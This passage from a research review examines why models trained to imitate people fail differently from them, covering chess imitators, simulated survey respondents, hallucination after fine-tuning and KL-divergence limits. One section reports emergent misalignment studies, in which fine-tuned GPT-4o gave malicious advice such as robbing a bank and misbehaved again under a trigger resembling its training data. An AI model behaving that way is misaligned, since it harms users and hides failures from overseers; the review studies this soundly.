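where the sum runs over all the moves $b$ that the model could choose. At a temperature of 1, the model draws moves with the frequencies it has learned. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always plays the likeliest one.

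Suppose players find the best move in a position 60% of the time and spread their errors evenly over eight other moves, at 5% each. A model that has learned these frequencies exactly will find the best move 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 95% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature near zero, it always chooses the most common move, which here is the best one, so it makes no errors.

Suppose that another position is a trap, in which 55% of players choose the same tempting mistake and 45% find the best move. At a temperature near zero, the imitator always chooses that mistake. If 47% of positions were traps like this and the rest were ordinary, the people and the imitator would have the same average error rate, 47%, even though their mistakes would be distributed differently. The people would make mistakes in both kinds of position, while the imitator would err in every trap and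 nowhere else.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that lowering the temperature is necessary for an imitator to outperform its best demonstrator under certain idealised conditions. They assume unlimited data, perfect training, and $k$ demonstrators who are equally likely to supply the move in any position. At a temperature of 1, the imitator's move probabilities are then the average of the demonstrators', so its average reward $R$ is the average of theirs:

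$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i)$$

Here $\hat f$ is the imitator and $f_i$ is the $i$-th demonstrator. An average cannot exceed its largest member, but a low temperature acts as a majority vote, which can outperform every demonstrator. This can happen when a single demonstrator makes random mistakes, or when several demonstrators each know different kinds of position well and guess in the others. The proof does not cover the case where demonstrators supply more of the data in positions they understand best.

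The researchers trained three networks on Lichess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The networks received the games only as text, without the board. Each played 300 games against Stockfish at three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but at a temperature of 1, neither surpassed the players it was trained on.

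The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. In 100 games played by the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than five points in some positions. We would expect this pattern if a low temperature mainly removes occasional serious mistakes.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 never surpassed them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that its data was not diverse enough, so the majority vote had fewer individual errors to remove. The stronger players' moves did vary less in common positions. Roughly speaking, random mistakes may explain the gap between 1000- and 1500-rated players, but not the gap between 1500- and 2000-rated players. However, the two successful networks both stopped at about 1500, so the third might also have failed because a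 small network can play only so well without seeing the board.

Removing random errors is one of several ways an imitator can outperform its demonstrators. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill denoising and distinguishes it from skill selection and skill generalization. The paper's experiments use simulated experts for all three, so they do not measure how human errors spread.

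### Drawing moves at random

Tests of Allie against people show how well an imitator plays when it draws its moves at random instead. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained Allie on 91 million fast games from Lichess, with the players' ratings and all the moves so far as inputs. They then had several versions of Allie, as well as Maia, play 7,483 games against 2,412 people. The table gives each program's performance rating against weak and very strong opponents.

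| Program | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Allie, moves drawn at random, imitating the opponent's level | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, always the likeliest move, imitating a 2500-rated player | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie with search, imitating the opponent's level | 1196 | 2528 |
| Maia, version closest to the opponent's rating | 1251 | 2138 |

Drawing moves at random reproduced the weak players' strength almost exactly. Against the strongest opponents, though, Allie was 364 points too weak, and always choosing the likeliest move closed only about a third of that gap. Adding search closed it entirely. Allie had learned only from human games, so the data was good enough to support expert play. What the plain imitator lacked was a way to look ahead. (Maia's second result is less informative because there is no Maia for players above 1999.)

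Zhang, Jacob and colleagues write that the versions without search blundered in ways that strong players do not. This supports the idea that imitation adds errors the demonstrators wouldn't make, but it is a judgement about the games rather than a count of blunders. Opponents also complained about Allie's blunders late in the game, though they knew they were playing a program. Yet Allie matched human moves more accurately towards the end of games. The two findings may be compatible, because the researchers measured accuracy in positions that people had reached, while the complaints were about positions that Allie had helped to create.

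### Blunder rates on the same boards

*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compares how often people and models trained to imitate them blundered in the same 183,426 positions, in all of which the person to move was short of time. When time was shortest, people blundered in 11.6% of positions. An imitator that received clock information blundered in 11.4%, and one without it blundered in 9.5%. When the researchers gave the first imitator false clock readings that showed plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0%.

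The imitator that was given no clock information played worse than people who had plenty of time and better than people who were in a hurry. It seems to have learned a single compromise between careful and hurried play.

This meets most of the requirements of a fair test, and an imitator with the right information passed it. When time was shortest, its moves also worsened its position by about as much on average as the human moves did. The difference was 1.4 hundredths of a pawn, which could be due to chance. But equal blunder rates don't show that the person and the imitator blundered on the same boards, and an average reveals little about how bad the worst blunders were. The imitator also moved only once from each position, so its errors could not build up over a game.

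The result casts doubt on a broader claim in *Otter* (2026), which describes another imitation model that predicts too few blunders. *Otter* attributes this shortfall to supervised learning itself, arguing that rare events carry little weight in the loss, and calls it a limitation of all earlier models of human chess. But the usual loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, including those of blunders. Although rare events are harder to learn from limited data, much of the shortfall may come from how the model chooses its moves.

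### The same mistake for a different reason

A model that imitates people can reproduce a beginner's blunder even when it has the information to play better. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected over a million positions in which the chess model Maia-2 blunders when its input specifies a weak player but finds the best move when the input specifies a strong one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating Maia-2 was imitating.

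Jiao and colleagues also recovered most of the strong play by retraining only the network's final layer, which makes up 8.2% of its parameters. In the lowest skill band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. Maia-2 could already solve these positions at a higher rating, so the figures don't describe its play in general.

A beginner who loses a queen has often failed to notice the threat. When Maia-2 makes the same move, its internal activity still contains information about the threat. The model and the beginner may therefore behave differently in unfamiliar positions or after further training, even if they make the same blunders in ordinary positions.

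### Centaur

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of imitation from one game to many psychology experiments. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict participants' choices, using Psych-101, a dataset of over ten million choices from such experiments.

Centaur's main test was to predict the choices of people whose data it had not seen, and it did so better than existing cognitive models. It received a person's real choices so far and predicted the next one, much as Maia predicts a move from a position that people reached. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur in rollouts, which they call open-ended simulations, and reported human-like behaviour. But similar typical behaviour doesn't show that Centaur makes long runs of bad choices as often as people do.

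*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts human choices remarkably well, but raises theoretical concerns. It disputes, for example, the idea that reproducing people's behaviour indicates that the model's underlying processes resemble human cognition. The study of Maia-2 gives a reason for caution, since the network made novice-like moves while still encoding much of what a stronger player would use.

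### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers and companies want to use language models in place of survey respondents. People have become hard to reach. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* estimates that roughly 0.5% to 2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer as different personas and rate each persona's feelings towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Study, a long-running survey, but the ratings varied less than people's did. If half the public detests a group and half adores it, simulated people who all give it a middling rating will have the same average.

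A broader comparison by the polling firm Verasight was similarly negative. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff asked 2,000 US adults and a matched set of simulated adults questions from across the research industry. The simulated sample did not reproduce human response patterns on either political or non-political questions. Verasight has a commercial interest in surveys of real people, though using outside researchers' questions limited its control over the test.

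Language models also depart from human behaviour in simple games. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) tested them on a game in which two players each ask for an amount of money from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so the requests roughly indicate how many steps ahead people reason. Nearly all the approaches tried, across many models, failed to reproduce the human distribution of requests.

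The survey and game results are weaker evidence about imitation than the chess results. ChatGPT's developers trained it to give useful answers, partly by reinforcement learning, rather than to imitate survey respondents, and the researchers then asked it to play a role. Its narrow range of answers could come from that training, from the prompt or from the way it samples words. A narrow range is also the opposite of erratic behaviour. A simulated public with too few extreme opinions resembles a chess program that always plays the most common move, because both leave out people who behave unusually.

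## Language models fine-tuned on example answers

A base model, trained only to continue text, imitates whoever wrote that text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate the people who wrote the example answers. Products such as ChatGPT have usually also been trained with reinforcement learning, so only base models and models fine-tuned directly from them are clean tests of imitation. Many experiments mix imitation with reinforcement learning because researchers fine-tune a finished product further.

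### How a correct answer can teach a model to invent one

Suppose somebody asks where Benedict is, and a writer who knows the place answers "Hubbard County". The training example contains the question and the answer, but not the knowledge the writer used. A model with no record of Benedict can lower its loss by memorising this answer, or by becoming more likely to name a plausible county whenever it gets a question of this kind. The second habit would carry over to other questions and lead to hallucinations, which are confident false statements by a language model. This model lacks the cue the writer relied on, unlike the clone that watched the dashboard light, which had a cue it should have ignored.

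The Benedict question comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), in which Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning Google's base model PaLM 2-S. They turned facts from the public database Wikidata into questions and answers. To find out which facts the model already had, they prompted it with each question ten times, using a different set of worked examples each time. Each time, they took the most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right, and 36% of the facts fell into this group.

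They then varied the share of unknown facts in a training set of fixed size. The more unknown facts the set contained, the fewer test questions the fine-tuned model got right. To check whether this was only because the model had fewer familiar facts to train on, the researchers also trained models on the familiar facts alone. After 50 passes through the data, these models did better than those trained on the full sets, so the unknown facts themselves had lowered accuracy.

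The harm came late. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones, and if training stopped after five to ten passes, leaving the unknown facts out made almost no difference. A simple equation described accuracy on the test questions, in percent, over the course of training:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{kn}}{N}-8.3\,\frac{N_{unk}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{kn}$ and $N_{unk}$ are the numbers of familiar and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half the training examples were familiar and half unknown, accuracy would reach about 40.6% once the model had learned all the familiar examples and none of the unknown ones. It would fall to 36.4% by the time the model had learned the unknown ones too.

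The table shows accuracy for three training sets. "Secure facts" are those for which the base model's likeliest answer was always correct.

| Training set | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 passes | Secure facts, early stop | Secure facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the model sometimes got right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |
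| Unknown facts only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After long training on unknown facts alone, the model got 44% of the facts it had reliably known before wrong. We would not expect someone who had memorised a list of unfamiliar addresses to forget who founded their own church. But this is an extreme case, and training on the natural mixture of known and unknown facts did far less damage. The example answers also came from a database and counted as correct by definition, so there is no human error rate to compare with the model's. Accuracy also doesn't show how much of the loss came from inventing answers and how much from forgetting.

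*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes follow-up work that fits the first explanation better. In one study, when fine-tuned models could not answer a question, their responses resembled the answers given for unfamiliar examples in the training data. Another study found that newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts.

### Facts that occur once

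Base models also invent facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on how often base models do this, extending a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). The limit depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training text.

A model might be trained on a text with 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Forty famous people account for 800 of them, at 20 each, and the other 200 are each about someone mentioned only once. That 20% share is called the singleton rate. According to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, it is also roughly the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone who is not in the text. The model cannot have learned that person's birthday, and birthdays follow no pattern that would let it work out the date. But the writers it imitates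 nearly always give a date, since people who write about a birthday usually know it. If the model gives dates as often as they do, it will be wrong about unfamiliar people 364 times in 365, and about 20% of its statements will be false.

The theorem puts this more carefully. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;sr-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

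where $sr$ is the singleton rate, $|E|$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. Take a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration. With 100 million examples, at least 18% of the model's answers will be wrong. With a million, the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%, and for the 1,000 statements above, the theorem guarantees nothing.

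It also rests on several assumptions. The facts have to be arbitrary, the training text free of errors, and the questions drawn from the same source as the text. Calibration matters most. A model could avoid false statements by answering "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person, but it would then say so far more often than the writers did, and $\delta$ would grow until the limit disappeared. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ should be small in base models, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. (The 2023 version had a further weakness. *Innovation* (2026) points out that its basic bound becomes empty once the text is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it, unless one adds another assumption.)

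In this idealised setting, the imitator makes many mistakes and the demonstrators make none, so imitation clearly adds failures. The cause is limited data, since a model that exactly matched the source of the text would make no errors either. The text is also selective, much like the robot demonstrations. It includes what people wrote when they knew a date, but seldom the times they were asked for one and had to admit they didn't know.

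The theorem does not cover products, because reinforcement learning can change how often a model admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards. They argue that models still guess because tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose announcing a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. At a threshold of 0.9 the deduction is nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, a product, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

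### Narrow examples with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change answers to questions unrelated to the examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the often-quoted 20% rate of such answers comes from eight questions that Betley's team had picked for showing interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

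The original study had two controls, models trained on secure code and models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect appeared in neither. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that the secure examples shared fewer than 5% of their requests with the insecure ones, so the two datasets differed in more than security. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a later study in which insecure code requested for teaching did cause some misalignment, though less than the plain insecure code.

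Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, made a tighter comparison by having GPT-4o write both good and bad answers to the same requests, for code and for eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Only the models fine-tuned on the bad answers became broadly misaligned. One of them, trained on bad advice about cars, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

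Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause in GPT-4o's internal activity. One pattern, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made that model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models largely reversed the misalignment. In ordinary text, the pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. A plausible reading is that a base model learns to imitate many kinds of writer, and that narrow bad examples shift it towards one of them instead of teaching it one kind of mistake. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, so it does not require training the model to imitate bad answers.

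The bad answers in both studies came from language models that the researchers had told to be wrong, rather than from people. Wang and colleagues also trained models on flawed human work, including 6,000 vulnerable functions from real software and about 5,000 poor answers to mathematics questions. In contrast to the earlier results, the models that still wrote coherently gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time, whichever human dataset they had learned from.

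Some models stopped writing coherently, becoming garbled and occasionally hostile after only five to ten training steps. This happened with sound human work as well as with flawed work. One model fine-tuned on ordinary Python functions written by people gave incoherent answers 8% of the time and misaligned ones 2% of the time. When a user asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, 28% of its answers were misaligned. The programmers' code presumably contained no such advice, so the model was not copying their failures.

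The incoherence may come more from the starting model than from the human examples. When GPT-4o reworded the human answers very slightly, models trained on the new versions were more coherent. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model already trained with reinforcement learning does poorly when trained to imitate text unlike its own. They did not repeat the experiment on a base model, which would have been a cleaner test of imitation.

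Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, including base models, on secure and insecure code, twice each with different random seeds, and scored their completions of 240 neutral sentences. Only two models, both with over 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned from insecure code in both runs. Two base models, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base, did so in only one run. So in base models, the purest imitators tested, the effect depended partly on chance in training, as the performance of cloned drivers had.

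As with the unfamiliar facts, the damage came late in training. Models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early usually prevented the misalignment.

Other studies report a wide range of rates. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports 17% to 35% in four models trained on other narrow datasets. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers mixed bad advice with an equal amount of ordinary chat, and only one of six small models showed a significant effect, at 18%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that small details of the data can produce misleading results. A few good examples seemed to correct its misaligned models almost immediately, but most of that effect disappeared after the researchers evened out the lengths of the answers.

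Retraining a misaligned model can also leave the failure in place under conditions that nobody tests. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of harmless behaviour, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. When they added instructions that resembled its original coding data, it again gave misaligned answers to two of the eight. Such a failure would barely affect an average over ordinary conversations, but someone who knows the trigger can predict it quite well.

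### Bias, variance and an imitated optimiser

Wrong answers can also vary from one attempt to the next, as DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays did. The split into bias and variance that Hägele and colleagues use can measure this variation even when a model gives probabilities for several options. It relies on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, whose value depends on the order of the two:

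$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{error}\big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $f$ is the set of probabilities from one attempt, and $\bar f$ is the average over attempts (the geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1). The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. Suppose there are two options, and a model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on one attempt and 0.5 on the next. The average is then 0.75, the bias is 0.29 and the variance is 0.11, so about 28% of the error is variance.

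Hägele and colleagues measured the share of error due to variance in models that had been through reinforcement learning, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The longer a model reasoned, the larger that share was. Even on a single question, attempts with longer-than-usual reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors varied more. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. These results don't isolate the effect of imitation.

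In one experiment, the demonstrator was a simple optimisation program that moved a point in fixed-length steps towards the bottom of a four-dimensional bowl, which was much steeper in some directions than in others. The program produced 20,000 paths from random starting points. Small transformers learned to predict the digits of each next step, using the same next-token training that produces a base model. The largest transformer had about five million parameters, a hundred times as many as the smallest. In testing, each transformer started from 4,096 points and took 2,048 steps of its own from each.

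Larger imitators ended closer to the bottom. Their total error shrank as size increased, but bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a growing share of the error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right goal before they learned to reliably follow a long course of action.

The variance in this experiment, however, comes from differences between starting points. The imitators always chose the likeliest digit, so they would have taken the same path each time from a given starting point. If an imitator always stopped one unit short of the bottom, on whichever side it began, its end points would form a ring around the bottom with their average at the centre. The calculation would then give zero bias and high variance, even though anyone could predict each failure. Hägele and colleagues also measured distance from the bottom of the bowl, not from where the demonstrator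 ended up. The result therefore shows how an imitator's errors change with its size, but does not show that the imitator was more erratic than the program it copied.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Today's products do very well on easy questions, which makes their occasional failures stand out. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked 18 models each question six times, then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each question in a group four times. A single mistake in a model's 24 attempts at a group lowers its score for that group to one third.

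The table gives the five best models. All are products that have had far more than imitation training.

| Model | One attempt | Same question, four attempts | Whole group, four attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

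The last column averages 86%. It would average about 60% if errors were random and equally likely on every attempt, but they are concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's first two scores are nearly equal, so it failed almost the same questions every time, but it is inconsistent between questions that look alike. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

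Kelly and colleagues did not measure whether people are more reliable than the models. Four people each answered one question from every group, once, without a calculator or other tools, so nobody answered the same question repeatedly or tried all four versions. They were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the one-attempt scores of all five models. That figure overstates human accuracy, because the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people solved. Before that and other checks, human accuracy was 80.3%. If each answer had an independent 90.8% chance of being right, a person would get all 16 answers right only about 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better than that, since their errors cluster too, but the data don't show by how much.

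Each exam question was kept only if at least one of a panel of models got it wrong during development, so models fail more often on the exam than they do at everyday tasks.

The evidence is better on which questions the models fail. People found questions about images the easiest and calculation and rule-following the hardest, while the models showed the reverse pattern. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Questions that all four people solved were no easier for the models than questions that one person missed. Such failures will surprise a user who judges difficulty by human standards, but they are less surprising to someone who knows other models, which often fail the same question. In one group of four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, but models rarely failed the other three.

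### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests will probably not appear in a test of 1,000, but a popular product might produce it many times a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate such risks without waiting for a failure. They use a language model's token probabilities to calculate how likely a request is to produce a particular harmful answer, even if the model never gives that answer. They call this the request's elicitation probability.

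Most of the risk comes from the requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one request in $n$ reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for large $n$,

$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big)\approx \alpha\log n+\beta$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest requests in a small test. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies $-\log Q$ by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The factor is then two thirds. The forecast for the riskiest in 10,000 is about one in 460, and for the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 60.

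To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of several dangerous substances. They made forecasts from at most 1,000 of these requests and compared the forecasts with the results for up to 90,000 others. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, whereas a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests was too low in 72%.

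Two of the four models in this test were base models and the other two were the products made from them. The reported accuracy pools all four, so it doesn't show whether rare behavior is easier or harder to forecast in pure imitators. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble those in the test, but users trying to defeat a model's safeguards will change their approach.

Small chances of failure also add up over many requests. If each of 500,000 requests had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer would be 39%, though no single request would look dangerous. Researchers can calculate this chance for a model from its probabilities, but for the people it imitates, they would have to wait for the failures to happen.

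## Why rare failures can differ when averages match

Training adjusts a cloned model to lower its average loss over all the recorded moments. That average can come close to its lowest achievable value even if the model does something disastrous far more often than any person would.

### What a small loss permits

With plenty of data, the cloning loss is the sum of the demonstrator's own unpredictability, which training cannot reduce, and the KL divergence between the human's action probabilities $h(a)$ and the model's $m(a)$:

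$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h\,\|\,m)=\sum_a h(a)\ln\frac{h(a)}{m(a)}$$

The sum weights each action by how often the human takes it. An action the human never takes has a weight of zero, so it adds nothing directly, however often the model takes it. It counts against the model only by leaving less probability for other actions.

Suppose a human driver never steers into oncoming traffic, while the model does so with probability $d$ and otherwise copies the human exactly. Under the model, every action the human does take then has probability $(1-d)\,h(a)$, and the divergence is

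$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h\,\|\,m)=\sum_a h(a)\ln\frac{1}{1-d}=-\ln(1-d)\approx d$$

Americans crash about once per million miles, according to the statistics that Yan and colleagues cite. Assume, for round numbers, that a driver makes 100 decisions a mile and that one bad decision causes each crash. The human rate is then 1 in 100 million decisions. A model with a divergence of only 0.0001 from that driver could make a crash-causing decision about once in 10,000, or once every 100 miles. That is 10,000 times the human rate. (Allowing for the fact that people do occasionally crash changes the divergence by about 0.1%.)

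The loss allows this to happen but does not make it inevitable. A model that brakes slightly more gently than people do might have the same divergence and no extra crashes. The loss cannot distinguish the two models because it does not measure consequences.

A low divergence does limit the danger, because a model with a divergence of $\epsilon$ takes actions the human never takes at most $1-e^{-\epsilon}$ of the time, at least in the situations the human meets. But lowering that limit to the human crash rate would require a divergence of about 1 in 100 million, which is far too small to measure. If the loss varies between examples with a standard deviation of 1, measuring its average to within 0.0001 takes about 100 million held-out examples, and measuring it to within 1 in 100 million takes 100 million times as many.

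The average also doesn't show where the errors are. A model could match the human perfectly in 9,999 situations out of 10,000 and have a divergence of 1 in the other, and the average would still be 0.0001. In that situation, the model could have a 63% chance of doing something no human would do.

A test drive would soon reveal that a car crashes every 100 miles. A model that crashes ten times as often as people is harder to detect, because it drives 100,000 miles between crashes and its extra crashes add less than 0.0000001 to the divergence.

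### Reversing the divergence

Swapping the two distributions weights each action by how often the model takes it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(m\,\|\,h)=\sum_a m(a)\ln\frac{m(a)}{h(a)}$$

When the KL divergence is weighted by the model's actions, an action the human never takes contributes $d\ln(d/0)$, which is infinite if the model gives that action any probability $d$ above zero. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) shows that behavioural cloning minimises the version weighted by the human's actions, which has an infinite penalty for leaving out something the human does but no explicit penalty for adding something the human doesn't do.

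They also show that GAIL, which trains an imitator against a discriminator, minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two orders. In the driver example, this divergence also grows only in proportion to $d$, so a GAIL imitator can achieve a low divergence and still have a worse tail than its demonstrator.

The reverse divergence is harder to use because it requires knowing how likely the human would have been to do what the model did, and recordings don't contain that. It also becomes infinite only for decisions people never make, and people do occasionally make decisions that cause crashes. If they do so once in 100 million decisions, a model with a reverse divergence of 0.0001 can still make a crash-causing decision about once in 64,000, nearly 1,600 times the human rate.

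Further training can make matters worse. Developers often apply reinforcement learning to an imitator with a penalty for moving too far from it, hoping this also keeps the final model close to the human. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that even if the human and the final model are both within a tiny KL divergence of the imitator, the final model's divergence from the human can be infinite. It is enough that both models have a small probability of taking an action the human never takes.

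### Why models give such actions any probability

The loss encourages hedging. If a model gives an action zero probability and the demonstrator then takes it, the loss is infinite, so it is safer to give everything a little. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe a language model's probabilities as a mixture:

$$P_\theta=\lambda P^*+(1-\lambda)\,Q$$

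where $P^*$ is the true distribution of human text, $Q$ spreads probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary, and $\lambda$ is close to 1. This is an idealisation, but it shows how a little hedging can matter. If $1-\lambda$ were 0.001 throughout a 500-token answer, there would be a 39% chance that at least one token came from $Q$, and most of the vocabulary makes no sense at any given point.

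When a model is only forecasting what a human will do, it is sensible to give some probability to actions it hasn't seen the human take. By a rule that goes back to Laplace, someone who has watched 10,000 decisions without seeing a particular action should still give it a chance of about 1 in 10,000 on the next one. But a model that chooses its own actions by sampling from these probabilities will sometimes take that action, even if the human never would.

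Developers can set a model's smallest probabilities to zero, which Hewitt and colleagues found can make long texts more plausible. But this also removes things people do say. After the words "My name", the language model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 96%, so a common rule that keeps only the most likely words, up to a total of 95%, rules out "My name was". In driving, such a cut-off might remove rare actions like emergency braking. Always choosing the most likely action has the same drawback, although it also removes occasional slips.

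An imitator whose output is limited to a single bell curve may also have to put most of its probability on actions the demonstrator never took. For example, a robot arm may steer between two safe routes, which *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) calls potentially dangerous.

### Situations missing from the data

So far, the calculations have assumed that the model has learned from every kind of situation it will meet. If a kind of situation makes up a share $p$ of all examples, the chance that it is missing from $n$ independent examples is

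$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

Lu and colleagues at Waymo had roughly 100,000 miles of logged driving. A situation that comes up on average once every 100,000 miles has a 37% chance of being missing from a log of that size, and one that comes up once every million miles has a 90% chance.

Any one of these situations hardly matters, but there may be a great many of them. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, each occurring once every million miles. About 905 of them will be missing from the log, and a car trained on it will meet one of those about every 1,100 miles. With ten times as much data, about 368 kinds will still be missing, and the car will meet one about every 2,700 miles, which is only about two and a half times less often.

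At 100 decisions a mile, an encounter every 1,100 miles accounts for about one decision in 110,000. A model that gets all of these decisions wrong still agrees with the human on more than 99.999% of decisions.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, analyse a simplified version of this problem, in which the demonstrator always does the same thing in a given situation and the learner treats each situation separately. They prove that a clone's average chance of choosing the wrong action is at most about $|S|/N$, where $|S|$ is the number of possible situations and $N$ is the number of demonstrated runs. Its expected shortfall comes entirely from runs that reach a situation missing from the data, where it can only guess. In the worst case, letting the learner consult the demonstrator while it practises doesn't help with the same number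 of runs.

Neural networks generalise, so what a model does in a new situation depends on which familiar situations produce similar activity inside the network. A self-driving car whose training log contains no mattresses on the road might brake for one as it would for a parked car, or drive on as it would over a shadow. The log doesn't determine which it will do, so two models trained on the same log may respond differently.

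A human driver who has never seen a mattress on the road still knows from life outside the car that it is solid and that somebody may come to fetch it. A driving log records very little of that knowledge. The driver can therefore respond sensibly to situations missing from the log, while a model trained only on the log has to extrapolate.

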